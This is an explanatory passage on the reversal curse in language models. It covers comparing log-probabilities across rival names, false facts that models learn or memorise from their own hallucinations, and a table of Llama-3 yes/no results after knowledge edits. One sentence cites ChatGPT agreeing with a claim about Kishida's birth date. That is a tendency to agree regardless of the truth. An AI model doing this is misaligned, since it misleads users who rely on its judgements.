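In the earlier example with four people, the description had a probability of 0.97 after Daphne's name and 0.01 after each of the other names. The difference in log probability is −0.03 − (−4.61), or 4.58, which strongly favours Daphne.

The rival names are necessary because a single log-probability mostly reflects the description's wording. A true ten-token description whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −6.9, and a shorter false one could easily score higher. Comparing the same description after different names removes this problem.

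The check has to name the two entities in the same order as the training text, but it can word the relation differently. A checker could test "A is the father of B" as "A's son is B" if the model has learned that the relations are inverses, as the models in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* had. For real facts, the checker may not know which order the training text used and would have to try both.

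The method needs a list of candidate names, and if the right one is missing, a wrong one will still rank first. The candidates should also be plausible. In another of their tests, Lampinen and colleagues chose wrong answers that had the same relation to something else in the data, so the model couldn't pick the right answer just because its words fitted the sentence. A checker could similarly use the names of other directors. The method also requires access to the model's log-probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Without them, the checker can ask what each candidate is known for and compare the written answers.

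Indirect evidence suggests that the approach can work. After name-first training, Lin and colleagues' models usually picked the right name from four options. Backward-trained models, such as those of Yin and colleagues, can make the corresponding comparison for facts learned in the other order. But nobody seems to have tested the restated comparison as a check on a model's own claims.

### False claims that the model has learned

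A high score in the trained order shows that a claim agrees with what the model has learned, but what it has learned may be false. If the training text had named Xavier Pendleton as the director of *A Journey Through Time*, that false claim would get the higher score.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on text whose errors were consistent with one another. Given pairs of true and false statements, models of three sizes preferred the true one only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding tasks that linked results in different areas, so that one could check another, raised this to between 61% and 71%. Consistent errors are therefore hard to detect from the model's preferences alone, though links to other facts can help.

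The falsehood may even come from the model itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorise their own invented facts during the training that follows pretraining. If a model later repeats one, a check that asks in the same order is likely to confirm it.

A reverse question can sometimes expose a falsehood that a model has learned. The false facts that Xu and colleagues edited into Llama-3, such as that Paris is the capital of England, would have passed nearly every forward check but failed nearly every reverse one. The reverse checks would have worked because the model already knew the true facts in that direction, and the edits changed only the forward direction. If the false claim had been about an invented film, the model would have had no earlier knowledge to contradict it.

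### Asking whether a reversed claim is true

The simplest check is to ask the model whether a claim is true. Xu and colleagues do this for reversed facts with yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 with four editing methods. ROME and AlphaEdit change the model's weights, WISE stores edits in a separate memory, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples.

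| Editing method | Forward answer | Reverse answer | "Yes" to the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

With every method, the model accepted the reversed claim more often than it produced the answer. In the first three rows, it still rejected most of the claims, although they agreed with the edits. Putting the fact in the prompt helped a great deal, but the model rejected nearly a quarter of the claims even then.

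Xu and colleagues also changed the definitions of concepts and asked the same kind of question for 902 of those concepts. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 5% to 41% across five models and four editing methods that alter the weights.

The correct answer was always "yes", so these scores could reflect either knowledge or a tendency to agree, like the one ChatGPT showed about Kishida's birth date. The test also lacks a matching yes/no question in the forward direction, so some of the "no" answers may come from the model's older knowledge about London rather than the reversal.

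Han and McClelland tested models on true/false statements about chess skill, and accuracy fell to chance when the names were reversed. This is closer to a fair test, but the facts compared only five people, and judging a ranking may differ from judging who directed a film.

No other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested true/false judgements of ordinary facts that a model learned in only one order. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* calls its four-option questions "verification", but they let the model compare candidates instead of judging a single claim.

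Such a test would be easy to build from the invented celebrities. Half of the claims would be true, and the other half would swap names between descriptions from the same group. Each claim would appear in both orders, as "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" and "*A Journey Through Time* was directed by Daphne Barrington". The model would judge each version twice, once immediately and once after describing the person from memory. If describing the person first made the model equally accurate on both orders, a user could check a reversed claim by asking for that description before asking the model to judge the claim.
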